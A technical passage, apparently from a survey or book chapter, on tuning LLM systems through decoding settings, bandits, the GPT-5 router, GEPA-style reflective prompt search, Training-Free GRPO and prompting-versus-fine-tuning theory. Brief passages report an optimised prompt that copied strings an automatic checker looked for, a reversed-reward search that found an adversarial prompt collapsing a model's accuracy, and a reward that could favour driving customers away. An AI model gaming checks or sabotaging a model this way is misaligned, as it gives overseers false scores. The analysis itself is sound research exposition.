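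| Benchmark | Model calls | Plain rule, $\tau=1$ | Tuned rule, $\tau=0.25$ | ReMaRL | Share of the gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 28.8 | 42.3 | 53.6 | 55% |
| GSM8K | 16 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 65.1 | 59% |
| MATH500 | 8 | 13.7 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 79% |
| MATH500 | 16 | 17.7 | 20.9 | 24.9 | 45% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 20.7 | 29% |
| HumanEval | 16 | 14.8 | 22.6 | 29.5 | 53% |
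| MBPP | 8 | 15.7 | 21.5 | 25.4 | 59% |
| MBPP | 16 | 23.3 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 66% |

In six of the eight cases, tuning one number gave more than half of the improvement. The policy still did better in all eight, by around ten points on GSM8K, so it had learned more than a better temperature. It also took far more compute. Each policy trained on 32,768 groups of eight answers, about 262,000 in all, not counting the groups that the software discarded because every answer earned the same reward.

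The actions available to the policy also affected accuracy. In a shorter training run with eight calls, ReMaRL scored 50.0% on GSM8K, but only 38.3% when it could not blank out earlier tokens. The tuned rule, which involved no policy training but could revise its choices, scored 42.3%.

Averaged over three runs, the policy still beat the tuned rule when trained on only four questions from each of two mathematics datasets. But in the p1 experiments, training on a single question could make a system prompt worse than having no system prompt. ReMaRL may have less room to memorise an answer because its network can only choose positions, not write text.

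### What a customer of a hosted model can still tune

All these policies act between generation steps. An operator can do this with an open-weight model, but a customer of a text API sends one request and waits for the reply. If the API accepts a temperature, the customer can set one value per request. A contextual bandit could choose that value for each ticket, much as the Adaptive Decoding module does when it picks one temperature per reply.

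Even this option is disappearing, since some of the newest hosted models reject or ignore temperature and top-p. An operator should first send the same requests at two very different temperatures and check that the variety of the replies changes. If it doesn't, the operator can learn only the settings the provider still honours, usually reasoning effort, the length cap and the choice of model, plus anything the operator's own software does before sending the request.

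### Retrieval settings

The shop also controls its help-centre search. *AutoRAG-HP* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used bandits to tune three settings of such a system: how many passages to include (five options), how much to compress them (five), and which embedding model to use for ranking them (three). These options give 75 combinations.

Their reward combined accuracy with the length of the input:

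$$\text{Reward}=w\cdot\text{acc}-(1-w)\,\frac{t}{t_{\max}},$$

where acc is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $t$ is the number of input tokens and $t_{\max}$ the largest possible number. The weight $w$ sets the balance, and a poor choice can defeat the purpose. With $w=0.1$, a correct answer that uses half of the maximum length earns $0.1-0.45=-0.35$. A wrong answer that uses a tenth of it earns $-0.1-0.09=-0.19$, so the bandit prefers the wrong answer.

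A single bandit would have to try all 75 combinations. Fu and colleagues used a top-level bandit to pick which setting to change and three lower-level bandits, one for each setting, to pick the new value. The other settings stay the same. This reduces the number of options to 16, with three at the top level and 13 below. But the reward for "five passages" depends on the compression used at the time, so the estimates mix the effects of several settings.

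To judge the bandits, they ran every combination on 350 questions per dataset and checked how many of the true best combinations each bandit had found. In the easy cases, where the combinations differed clearly, they report that the bandits found about 80% of the top five with roughly 20% of the model calls that the full search needed. With GPT-4 as the task model, all the easy cases had $w=0.1$, where the bandit mostly has to learn that short inputs are cheap.

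When accuracy and cost counted equally and the embedding model was fixed, the two-level bandit found only 10% of the top three combinations on one dataset and 17% on the other. Picking three of the 25 combinations at random would find 12% on average. The bandit could still have done well despite these low figures, because several combinations may be almost equally good, and choosing the fourth-best would then lose little reward. As with system prompts, though, the bandit can only learn which options are better if their rewards differ by more than chance variation.

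### Reasoning effort as an action

The same kind of reward works for reasoning effort, with the cost of the call replacing the input length. Suppose a ticket that the assistant fails to resolve costs the shop $3 in staff time, and high effort costs 4 cents more per ticket than low effort. On delivery questions, high effort raises the resolution rate from 90% to 91%, which saves 3 cents per ticket, less than the extra 4 cents. On refund disputes, it raises the rate from 50% to 62%, which saves 36 cents. The best policy therefore uses low effort for delivery questions and high effort for refund disputes.

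A contextual bandit would learn the second half of this policy much sooner. With the error rates of the earlier A/B test, the shop would need, at each level of effort, about 260 disputes to detect the 12-point difference but about 13,500 delivery questions to detect the one-point difference. A wrong choice on delivery questions costs only about a cent per ticket.

Higher reasoning effort also makes replies slower, and the shop's reward counts a ticket as resolved even if the customer gives up waiting. An optimiser could then favour high effort partly because the delay makes customers give up. To prevent this, the shop would have to count abandoned conversations as failures or subtract a penalty for each second of waiting.

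Choosing a model is the same problem with another list of options. If two models each accept five levels of effort, the bandit must compare ten combinations, and the cheaper model at high effort may do better than the more expensive one at low effort. Software that makes this choice for each request is called a router.

### The GPT-5 router

The largest known attempt to learn such choices from real use was the router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the company continuously trained the router on three signals: when users switched models, how often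 they preferred each response, and measured correctness.

These signals could support a contextual bandit, but *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture or the training methods. People outside the company therefore can't tell whether it used reinforcement learning or how it weighed the three signals. Each signal is also incomplete. For example, a switch from the fast model to the reasoning model is useful evidence that the fast answer was inadequate, but this signal misses users who give up and leave without switching.

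Fortune (2025) reported that many critics blamed the router for GPT-5's poor reception, and that many users had expected a single model but got a network of stronger and weaker ones. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, which left automatic routing only partly in place.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped using a router that automatically sent some questions from free users and subscribers on Go, its cheapest plan, to its reasoning model. Their questions now went to the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose otherwise. The news summary *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but that the number of people using ChatGPT each day had suffered because users preferred speed to better answers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI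 Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting instead. Both explanations are plausible, since the reasoning model was slower and more expensive.

If the account of daily users is right, the router may have done well on the signals it learned from and still harmed the product. Measured correctness doesn't include waiting time. Preference rates might reflect it, but only among people who stay long enough to compare the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users that a slower answer is often a better one. That may be true of hard questions, but it doesn't help someone who wants a quick fact.

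Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list a new menu for the Plus and Pro plans on 10 June 2026. It offered effort levels from Instant upwards and an option to let Instant switch to Medium when a question needed more reasoning. On 14 September, OpenAI announced, without giving a reason, that it was retiring automatic switching to reasoning for these plans too. Users can still choose a level by hand, and ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes.

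At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had said it planned to build both abilities into a single model. The GPT-6 version of ChatGPT that began rolling out on 7 October 2026 addresses the delay from reasoning more directly. It can begin its answer while still reasoning and add further findings later.

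## Prompt search guided by written feedback

Most of the optimisers described so far learn only from numbers. If the support assistant fails to resolve a ticket, the reward is 0, whether it quoted the wrong refund limit, skipped the order lookup or annoyed the customer. The record of the run usually shows which of these happened, and reflective prompt search uses that record. *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents one version of this method as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

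### One round of GEPA

The operator supplies a starting prompt, a scoring function and two sets of examples, one for feedback and one for validation. The scoring function can return text along with the score, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the rules that a reply broke. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a parent prompt from the pool.
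2. It runs the parent on a small batch from the feedback set, three examples in the published experiments, and records the reasoning, tool calls, outputs, scores and written feedback.
3. A language model, here called the reflection model, reads the parent's instruction and these records and writes a new version. If the system uses several prompts in sequence, GEPA revises one of them per round.
4. The software runs the new prompt, the child, on the same three examples and discards it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
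5. If the child passes, the software runs it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

Suppose the assistant promises a refund on a clearance item, and a colleague notes that customers can exchange clearance items but not get refunds for them. The reflection model can put that rule into the system prompt at once. A prompt policy that learns only from scores would have to write the rule by chance, and the shop would then need enough tickets to see that the rule helps.

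Three examples make a rough filter. If the parent and the child each resolve a ticket 70% of the time, the child still wins by luck in about a third of cases. If the child is better and resolves 80%, it fails the test in about 58% of cases. The filter saves money, since a full validation run took up to 300 rollouts in the published experiments. *optimize_anything* (2026), which describes a general tool that uses GEPA by default, adds that small batches let the reflection model focus on a few problems instead of trying to improve everything at once.

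The instructions to the reflection model also affect what ends up in the prompt, because they tell it to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and include it. This is useful for company rules, but it also encourages the kind of copying seen in GEPA's AIME prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 195, adding notes on individual training tasks that included exact file paths and strings the automatic checker looked for.

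### Choosing a parent from the Pareto front

One prompt dominates another if it scores at least as high on every validation example and higher on at least one. GEPA chooses parents only from its Pareto front, the prompts that have the top score on some example and that no other prompt dominates. The table shows three prompts and four validation tickets, with a 1 for each resolved ticket.

| Prompt | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 | Average |
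|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

For each ticket, the software lists the prompts with the highest score: A, B and C for ticket 1, A and B for ticket 2, A for ticket 3, and C for ticket 4. A dominates B because it resolves every ticket that B does, plus ticket 3, so the software removes B. A is now on three lists and C is on two, so the software picks A as the next parent with probability 3/5 and C with probability 2/5.

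B and C have the same average, but C resolves ticket 4, which A does not. A search that always revised the prompt with the highest average would never revise C, and so would not build on what C does right on that ticket. The terse and careful prompts from the earlier example, which tied at 50% because each suited a different kind of ticket, would both stay on the front. The search still chooses the final prompt by its average, so the front only affects which prompts get revised. With one rollout per example, a prompt can get onto the front by luck.

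Agrawal and colleagues tested the Pareto rule on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B. It raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

### The published comparison with GRPO

The main experiment used six tasks to compare GEPA with GRPO, which trained Qwen3-8B's weights, and with MIPROv2, then the leading prompt optimiser. MIPROv2 prepares candidate instructions and sets of worked examples, 18 of each in these runs. It then tests combinations of them, using a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which to try next. It relies on the scores and does not diagnose individual failures.

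| Task | Written feedback that GEPA received | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several Wikipedia articles | Relevant articles not yet found | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer: finding the articles needed to check a claim | Correct articles found and still missing | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without leaking personal details | Separate scores for quality and leaks | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
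| IFBench: obeying precise constraints | Constraints met and broken | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | – | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | – | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

According to the GEPA abstract, GEPA outperforms GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. In the ICLR version, Agrawal et al. (2026) clarified that these gains are in percentage points and lowered the maximum to 19. On AIME-2025, GRPO scored six points higher than GEPA.

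The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO ran for 24,000. The full GEPA run used 3,593 rollouts, since nobody could know after 678 that the search would find nothing better. Over complete runs, GEPA used about 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. Most of GEPA's rollouts went to validation, so a smaller validation set would reduce the total further but make the choice of the best prompt less reliable.

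GEPA also works with models whose weights the operator cannot access. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score over the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2. The GEPA runs for all six tasks cost $86 in total. An optional step that combines prompts from separate branches of the search raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by another point, but it cut Qwen3-8B's IFBench score to 28.2, well below the starting prompt's score.

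### Several differences at once

The comparison with GRPO is useful to someone choosing between two ready-made procedures, but it doesn't show why GEPA did better, because the two methods differed in two ways. GEPA changed the prompt instead of the weights, and it received written feedback in addition to the one number per rollout that GRPO received.

The feedback seems to matter a lot. HotpotQA and HoVer account for 93% of GEPA's total advantage over GRPO across the six tasks, and on the other four GEPA led by only 0.7 points on average. In those two tasks, the feedback lists the articles that the system should have retrieved, which is a large part of the correct answer. GRPO received only the score, which doesn't directly show which searches failed.

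The GRPO runs may also have been weak. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights to save compute, and accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If those are the same steps as the 500 in a run, GRPO changed the weights only 25 times. They did try several settings by hand. They also trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so LoRA alone probably doesn't explain it.

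The other optimisers in the study give a cleaner comparison, because they all change text. MIPROv2 learned from scores with about the same rollout budget as GEPA, and GEPA beat it by about 7 points on average with either model, which fits the idea that written feedback helps. But TextGrad, in which a language model criticises the current prompt and then applies its own criticism, received nearly the same feedback as GEPA and averaged 59.1 with GPT-4.1 Mini, only half a point above MIPROv2. Written feedback therefore wasn't enough by itself, and how GEPA used it also mattered.

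GEPA has shown little advantage in accuracy over reinforcement learning that also tunes text. It had none in the tests by Gao and colleagues. The prompt writer trained by Singhal and colleagues beat it on two of three benchmarks, even though they ran GEPA at its highest budget, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reflection model and the full validation set for choosing the winning prompt.

### One line of revisions, or better examples

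Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, removed most of GEPA's components, including the pool of prompts and the Pareto front. Their method keeps a single prompt and repeatedly runs it, gives the results to a strong language model and asks for a revision. They report that it matches or beats GEPA with fewer rollouts, and that its lead grows as the model writing the revisions gets stronger.

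This seems to contradict the experiment in which the Pareto rule doubled the gain. Both results could be right, since that experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. A weak reflection model often proposes bad edits, so it benefits more than a strong one from a pool, which lets the search go back to an earlier prompt. The shop could reasonably start with the simple loop and add a pool only if the revisions stop helping.

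*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, September 2026) keeps GEPA's search but changes which examples the reflection model reads. GEPA takes them from a shuffled list, regardless of the parent's weaknesses. AdaGEPA looks up the parent's past scores and replaces at most one of the three examples with one that targets a weakness. For instance, if a dialogue assistant identifies what customers want but records the wrong dates, AdaGEPA can insert a dialogue that tests dates. This requires no extra model calls, but someone has to write a rule for each task that links examples to weaknesses.

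Chen and colleagues settled on replacing only one example after first trying to fill the whole batch with difficult or neglected ones. That approach produced better prompts early in the search, but the advantage did not consistently last. An edit that fixes three hard cases can break behaviour that was already correct. With one replacement, AdaGEPA reached higher average validation scores than GEPA's default on six benchmarks with the same rollout budgets. Because the search maximises validation scores, a test on new examples is more convincing. In their first study of customer-service dialogues, the prompts AdaGEPA found with half the budget beat those GEPA found with the full budget on dialogues that neither search had used.

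### What a rewritten prompt fixes

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., October 2026) examines where GEPA's gains come from. It tests two recent open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reflection model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek's score fell slightly, and for Qwen the search returned the one-line starting prompt unchanged.

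GEPA's largest gain in the original study was on HotpotQA, but the task was different there. The system had to write search queries, and GEPA's prompt instructed it to look for articles that the first search had missed. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that already included the two it needed, so there were no queries to improve.

DeepSeek's winning prompt for MATH-500 told the model to output only the boxed answer and to follow formatting rules, such as keeping exact values instead of decimals. The researchers checked every problem whose result had changed. Eighteen answers went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the original prompt had led the model to use all 4,096 of its allowed tokens without giving a visible answer. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically correct but in a form that the scorer rejected, such as 106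 instead of 106°. The researchers found no case in which GEPA's prompt had corrected faulty reasoning.

These gains are still useful if the operator's software has to read the answer, and average response time also fell from 66 to 46 seconds. But the gains are weak evidence that reflection makes a model better at mathematics, and the same may be true of other benchmark gains that nobody has checked answer by answer. The Qwen prompt also contained many formatting rules, although the researchers did not audit its answers in the same way. It was much longer than the original prompt, which raised total token use per successful reply by 63%.

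The study also gives a rough size for the kind of lucky lead that inflated Slingshot's measured gains. When an optimiser picks the best of $k$ prompts on $n$ validation examples and none truly beats the starting prompt, the lead is about

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the two prompts' scores. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts and 100 examples, this comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's validation gain was 1.3 points, and it disappeared on the test set. On MATH-500 the figure was 3.4 points, and the gain of 6.0 carried over.

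Written feedback can also lead to a plausible but harmful rule. SkillOpt, the other optimiser in the study, produced an instruction for DeepSeek to include qualifiers in its HotpotQA answers, so that "8,211" became "8,211 at the 2010 census". This raised the score by 0.8 points on the examples used for selection but lowered it by 6.2 points on the test set.

The starting prompt matters as well. When Giummarra and colleagues started from a carefully written HotpotQA prompt in a pilot, GEPA searched for almost ten hours and returned it unchanged. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt for school arithmetic and reduced accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%. The reflection model can only fix a fault that it diagnoses correctly. A method that tested several explicit hypotheses about the cause, and sometimes restarted from scratch, reached 87.6% from the same prompt.

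GEPA has done little to raise success rates on long agent tasks with a stronger model. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to try to improve agents built on GPT-5.4, with two kinds of agent software, on a banking benchmark and a coding benchmark. Changes in the average success rate ranged from −1.8 to +2.7 points. Every revised agent solved some tasks that the original had failed in all eight attempts, and failed others that the original had solved at least once.

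### Training-Free GRPO

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) keeps GRPO's groups of scored answers but replaces the weight update with written lessons. The task model answers each training question five times, and the software scores every answer. If a group contains both good and bad answers, the model summarises each one, explains why some did better and writes a short lesson. It then adds the lesson to a library, uses it to change or delete an existing entry, or leaves the library as it is. The library goes into the prompt for the next round.

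The team calls the lesson a "semantic advantage" because it replaces the numerical weight that GRPO gives each answer. The model samples its answer $y$ to question $q$ from $\pi_\theta(y\mid q,\mathcal E)$, where $\mathcal E$ is the library. GRPO changes this distribution by updating $\theta$, while the training-free version updates $\mathcal E$.

This is reinforcement learning in the broad sense, since rewards shift the model towards answers that score better. It isn't a policy-gradient method, because no formula connects the lesson to the gradient of the expected reward. The procedure adds each lesson to the library without first testing whether it helps, so the library can include wrong lessons. GEPA is also reinforcement learning in this broad sense, but it tests each revision.

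With 100 training questions and three passes, the method needed 1,500 scored answers and cost about $18. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which could also run code, improved from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. Three variants show what contributed:

| Variant | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Lessons the model wrote without attempting any questions | 79.8 | 67.3 |
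| One answer per question, with nothing to compare | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Groups of answers, without the correct solutions | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Full method | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Most of the gain required both a group to compare and the correct solutions for scoring it. The lessons alone were not enough.

The team also claims better results than reinforcement learning on the weights of 32-billion-parameter models, which cost $10,000 or more, but it used DeepSeek, which has 671 billion parameters and was ahead of all those models before it was given any lessons. Weight training did better when the models were similar in size. The written lessons raised Qwen3-32B from 29.1% to 33.5% on AIME 2024, while weight training raised Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to as much as 67.0%.

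Frozen weights are a weaker safeguard than suggested by another claim, that they keep learning stable much as GRPO's KL penalty does. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward to search for harmful prompts, GEPA found one that added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its replies with the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer.

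### When a score is enough

Scores are enough when the operator only has to choose among existing candidates, as in an A/B test or a bandit. They also suit temperature, reasoning effort and other generation settings, which have no wording to revise. A prompt policy can learn from scores alone if rollouts take little compute and its prompts differ enough in quality to produce clearly different scores.

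Written feedback is most useful when rollouts are expensive, the evaluator can identify what went wrong, and adding a sentence to the prompt could fix it. Such problems include a missing article, a broken format or an unstated company rule. A prompt can't fix a mathematical step that the model is unable to perform, however clearly the feedback describes the error. The reflection model also has to be good enough to distinguish a general fault from a coincidence in three examples.

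Colleagues' notes on fifty failed tickets would probably lead to better instructions than several thousand 0-or-1 scores, but the support shop would still need the scores to test whether those instructions work.

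## How tuning inputs differs from fine-tuning weights

If the support shop ran its assistant on an open-weight model, it could teach the rule about clearance items by adding a sentence to the system prompt, or by training the model on replies that follow the rule until it does so without the prompt. A customer with an ordinary clearance ticket might notice no difference, but the two methods differ in what else they can make the model do, how much they cost, and how they affect the model's other behavior.

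This comparison concerns the task model only, since a prompt policy has trained weights of its own.

### Reachable behaviour and behavioural divergence

Write $q_0(y\mid z,x)$ for the probability that the unaltered task model produces output $y$ when it receives prompt $z$ and ticket $x$. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical framework without new model experiments, defines the behaviours reachable with a prompt of at most $L$ tokens as

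$$\Pi_P(L)=\{\,q_0(\cdot\mid z,\cdot)\;:\;|z|\le L\,\}$$

and the behaviours reachable by changing weights as

$$\Pi_W=\{\,\pi_\theta\;:\;\theta\in\Theta\,\},$$

where $\Theta$ contains every setting of the weights that the architecture allows. An optimiser usually searches only a small part of either set. A prompt search can therefore beat a training run even if some setting of the weights would have been better than any prompt.

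Tuning inputs and fine-tuning weights both move probability from some texts to others. The formula that turns logits into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so even before training, the model has some chance of producing any finite text, unless a setting such as top-p removes tokens. Training can turn a reply so rare that nobody would ever have sampled it into a common one.

Behavioural divergence measures how much probability has moved:

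$$d(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

the KL divergence between the task model's outputs after tuning and before it, averaged over tickets. The KL penalties on prompt policies in the earlier experiments compared distributions over prompts, whereas this formula compares distributions over the task model's replies.

Limiting a prompt's length does not limit this divergence. Suppose an English-language assistant starts one reply in a million with "Bonjour", and the shop adds the instruction "Reply only in French", which raises that share to 99%. The first token alone then contributes at least

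$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.000001}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.999999}\approx 13.6,$$

and the rest of the reply can only add to it. By contrast, 500 tokens about delivery to a country where the shop has no customers might leave the divergence near zero. Training can also change billions of weights while a KL penalty keeps the divergence small.

An operator who can read the model's probabilities can estimate the divergence by sampling replies from the tuned version and averaging the log-ratio of their probabilities under the two versions. If the API returns only text, the operator has to compare replies on a fixed set of tickets.

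### What 500 tokens can carry

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows $150{,}000^{500}$ prompts of 500 tokens. Choosing one of them conveys at most $500\times\log_2 150{,}000\approx 8{,}600$ bits.

LoRA trains a small set of added weights. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and uses $W+BA$ in its place, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that training adjusts. If $W$ is 4096 by 4096 and the adapter has rank 16, $B$ is 4096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4096, so there are $2\times4096\times16=131{,}072$ trainable parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 2.1 million bits, some 240 times as many as the prompt, and a model has many such matrices.

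The difference matters when a task consists of arbitrary facts. Suppose the shop has 20,000 old orders, each marked as eligible or ineligible for a goodwill refund without any pattern. There are $2^{20{,}000}$ possible lists but only about $2^{8{,}600}$ prompts. For most lists, no 500-token prompt can make any model answer correctly about every order. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, use the same kind of count to prove that some long answers are out of reach of much shorter prompts. (The sensible solution for the shop is a database and a lookup tool.)

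Parameter counts don't measure how far a prompt can change behaviour, because a few tokens can trigger an ability stored in billions of weights. They also overstate what an adapter can express, because different parameter values can have the same effect. Doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, and many other adapters produce nearly identical replies.

Often neither limit matters, because the optimiser gets too little information to fill even the prompt. A score of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit, so 3,000 rollouts scored this way provide at most 3,000 bits about the task. Written feedback can provide far more per rollout.

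A small capacity should also make it harder to memorise the training examples. Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, and the number of examples it requires is proportional to the prompt's length. For a 500-token prompt and a vocabulary of 150,000, their formula requires about 4.8 million examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that success rates on training and new examples differ by at most ten percentage points. GEPA's published experiments used at most 300 validation examples. The required number is so large because the guarantee has to hold for any transformer, task and prompt of that length, including a prompt chosen to exploit the training examples.

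### The limits of a prefix

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes text in layers. In each layer, every token spreads its attention over the tokens before it and takes a weighted average of their vectors. The attention weights always sum to 1, so a prefix can only get attention by taking it from the rest of the text. If $a_i$ is the weight on token $i$ of the ticket without the prefix, the weight with it is

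$$a_i'=(1-\lambda)\,a_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes.

Suppose a token gives 50% of its attention to "parcel", 30% to "late" and 20% to "nine". If a prefix takes 40% of the attention, the three shares fall to 30%, 18% and 12%, and "parcel" still gets two and a half times as much as "nine". The prefix also adds its own vectors to the average, which shifts the result. Changing the layer's weights can make "nine" outrank "parcel" in that layer, but adding a prefix cannot.

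In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) concluded from this property that prefix-tuning, which learns continuous vectors for the prefix, is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning and cannot learn tasks that require new attention patterns. Text prompts are even more restricted because they can only use the vectors of real tokens.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the fixed ratios hold only when a single layer is compared with the same layer without its prefix. A prefix in a lower layer changes the vectors that reach the layers above, so those layers can distribute their attention quite differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The tuned models still performed badly,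 so the fixed ratios are probably not the main reason for prefix-tuning's poor results.

Some theorems seem to contradict the first result. One appears in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024). According to Yu and colleagues, results of this kind depend on transformers specially designed to respond to prompts. These results show what prompting could do with a suitable model, which may not be the one an operator has.

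Yu and colleagues also find that when an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the model's average loss per token on that answer. The prompt can still determine the whole answer while affecting the probabilities of only its first few tokens. For example, after "Reply only in French" has produced a few French words, the model would probably continue in French without the instruction. A prompt can also be so much longer than the query and the answer that the model gives nearly the same answer to different queries of equal length that end in the same token. They prove that such a prompt length exists for every transformer, but it could be far beyond what any operator would use.

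They also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Finding the best weights for a neural network is NP-hard in general too, so this result does not favour either method.

### Prompting as conditioning

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained model as an approximate Bayesian predictor. Having trained on many tasks, the model uses the text in its context as evidence about which task it now faces, and predicts the next token accordingly. A prompt adds evidence before the user's text arrives. On this view, a long enough prompt can make an ideal predictor near-optimal for any single task that its training covered. Prompting may fail if the target is a mixture of tasks or a task unlike anything in training.

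The experiments used small networks trained on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly at random. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$, the mean of the Beta distribution that Thompson sampling uses. If the target is a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a long prefix with one head in every five flips brings the prediction close to 20%. Six soft vectors were enough for near-perfect predictions, but no sequence of six actual flips was.

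Now suppose each sequence comes from one of two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. The table shows the probability that the next flip is heads.

| Predictor | After one head | After ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the two coins | 68% | 80% |
| Ideal pretrained predictor, no prefix | 67% | 92% |
| The same predictor, after a prefix of two heads and two tails | 57% | 81% |

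The prefix corrects the late prediction but makes the early one worse. In the experiments, no prefix made the network optimal on the two-coin task, even with 25 soft vectors. LoRA and full fine-tuning both did, because they could change how the network updates its predictions.

A large language model is less restricted than this, since its training text contains many instructions like "if this, do that". A prompt with instructions to answer delivery questions briefly and refund disputes carefully probably counts as one familiar task for such a model. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which tasks would be new to today's largest models. A prompt can supply a missing fact, such as the rule on clearance items, but the model must already have the skills to apply it.

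### Training as conditioning

Reinforcement learning on the weights has a Bayesian interpretation too, provided it includes a KL penalty. Without one, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect and other outputs are nearly as good. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

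and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior and the exponentiated reward is the evidence.

Suppose 20% of the assistant's replies check the order before answering, and those replies earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. Ideal training would raise that share to 29% with $\beta=2$, 65% with $\beta=0.5$, and almost 100% with $\beta=0.1$.

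If $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is proportional to the probability that a colleague would approve reply $y$, then $\pi^*$ is the original model's distribution conditioned on approval. An ideal Bayesian predictor would produce the same distribution without any training if told in its prompt that a colleague approved the reply. The shop could also sample from that distribution by generating replies and sending only those the colleague approves.

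Real systems only approximate this. A model's response to such an announcement depends on what followed similar sentences in its training data. There may also be no prompt or setting of the weights that can represent the target distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that results about where training converges only suggest what happens in practice, where developers often stop training much earlier. Korbak and colleagues note that their account does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as other researchers had observed.

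### Access, cost and reversal

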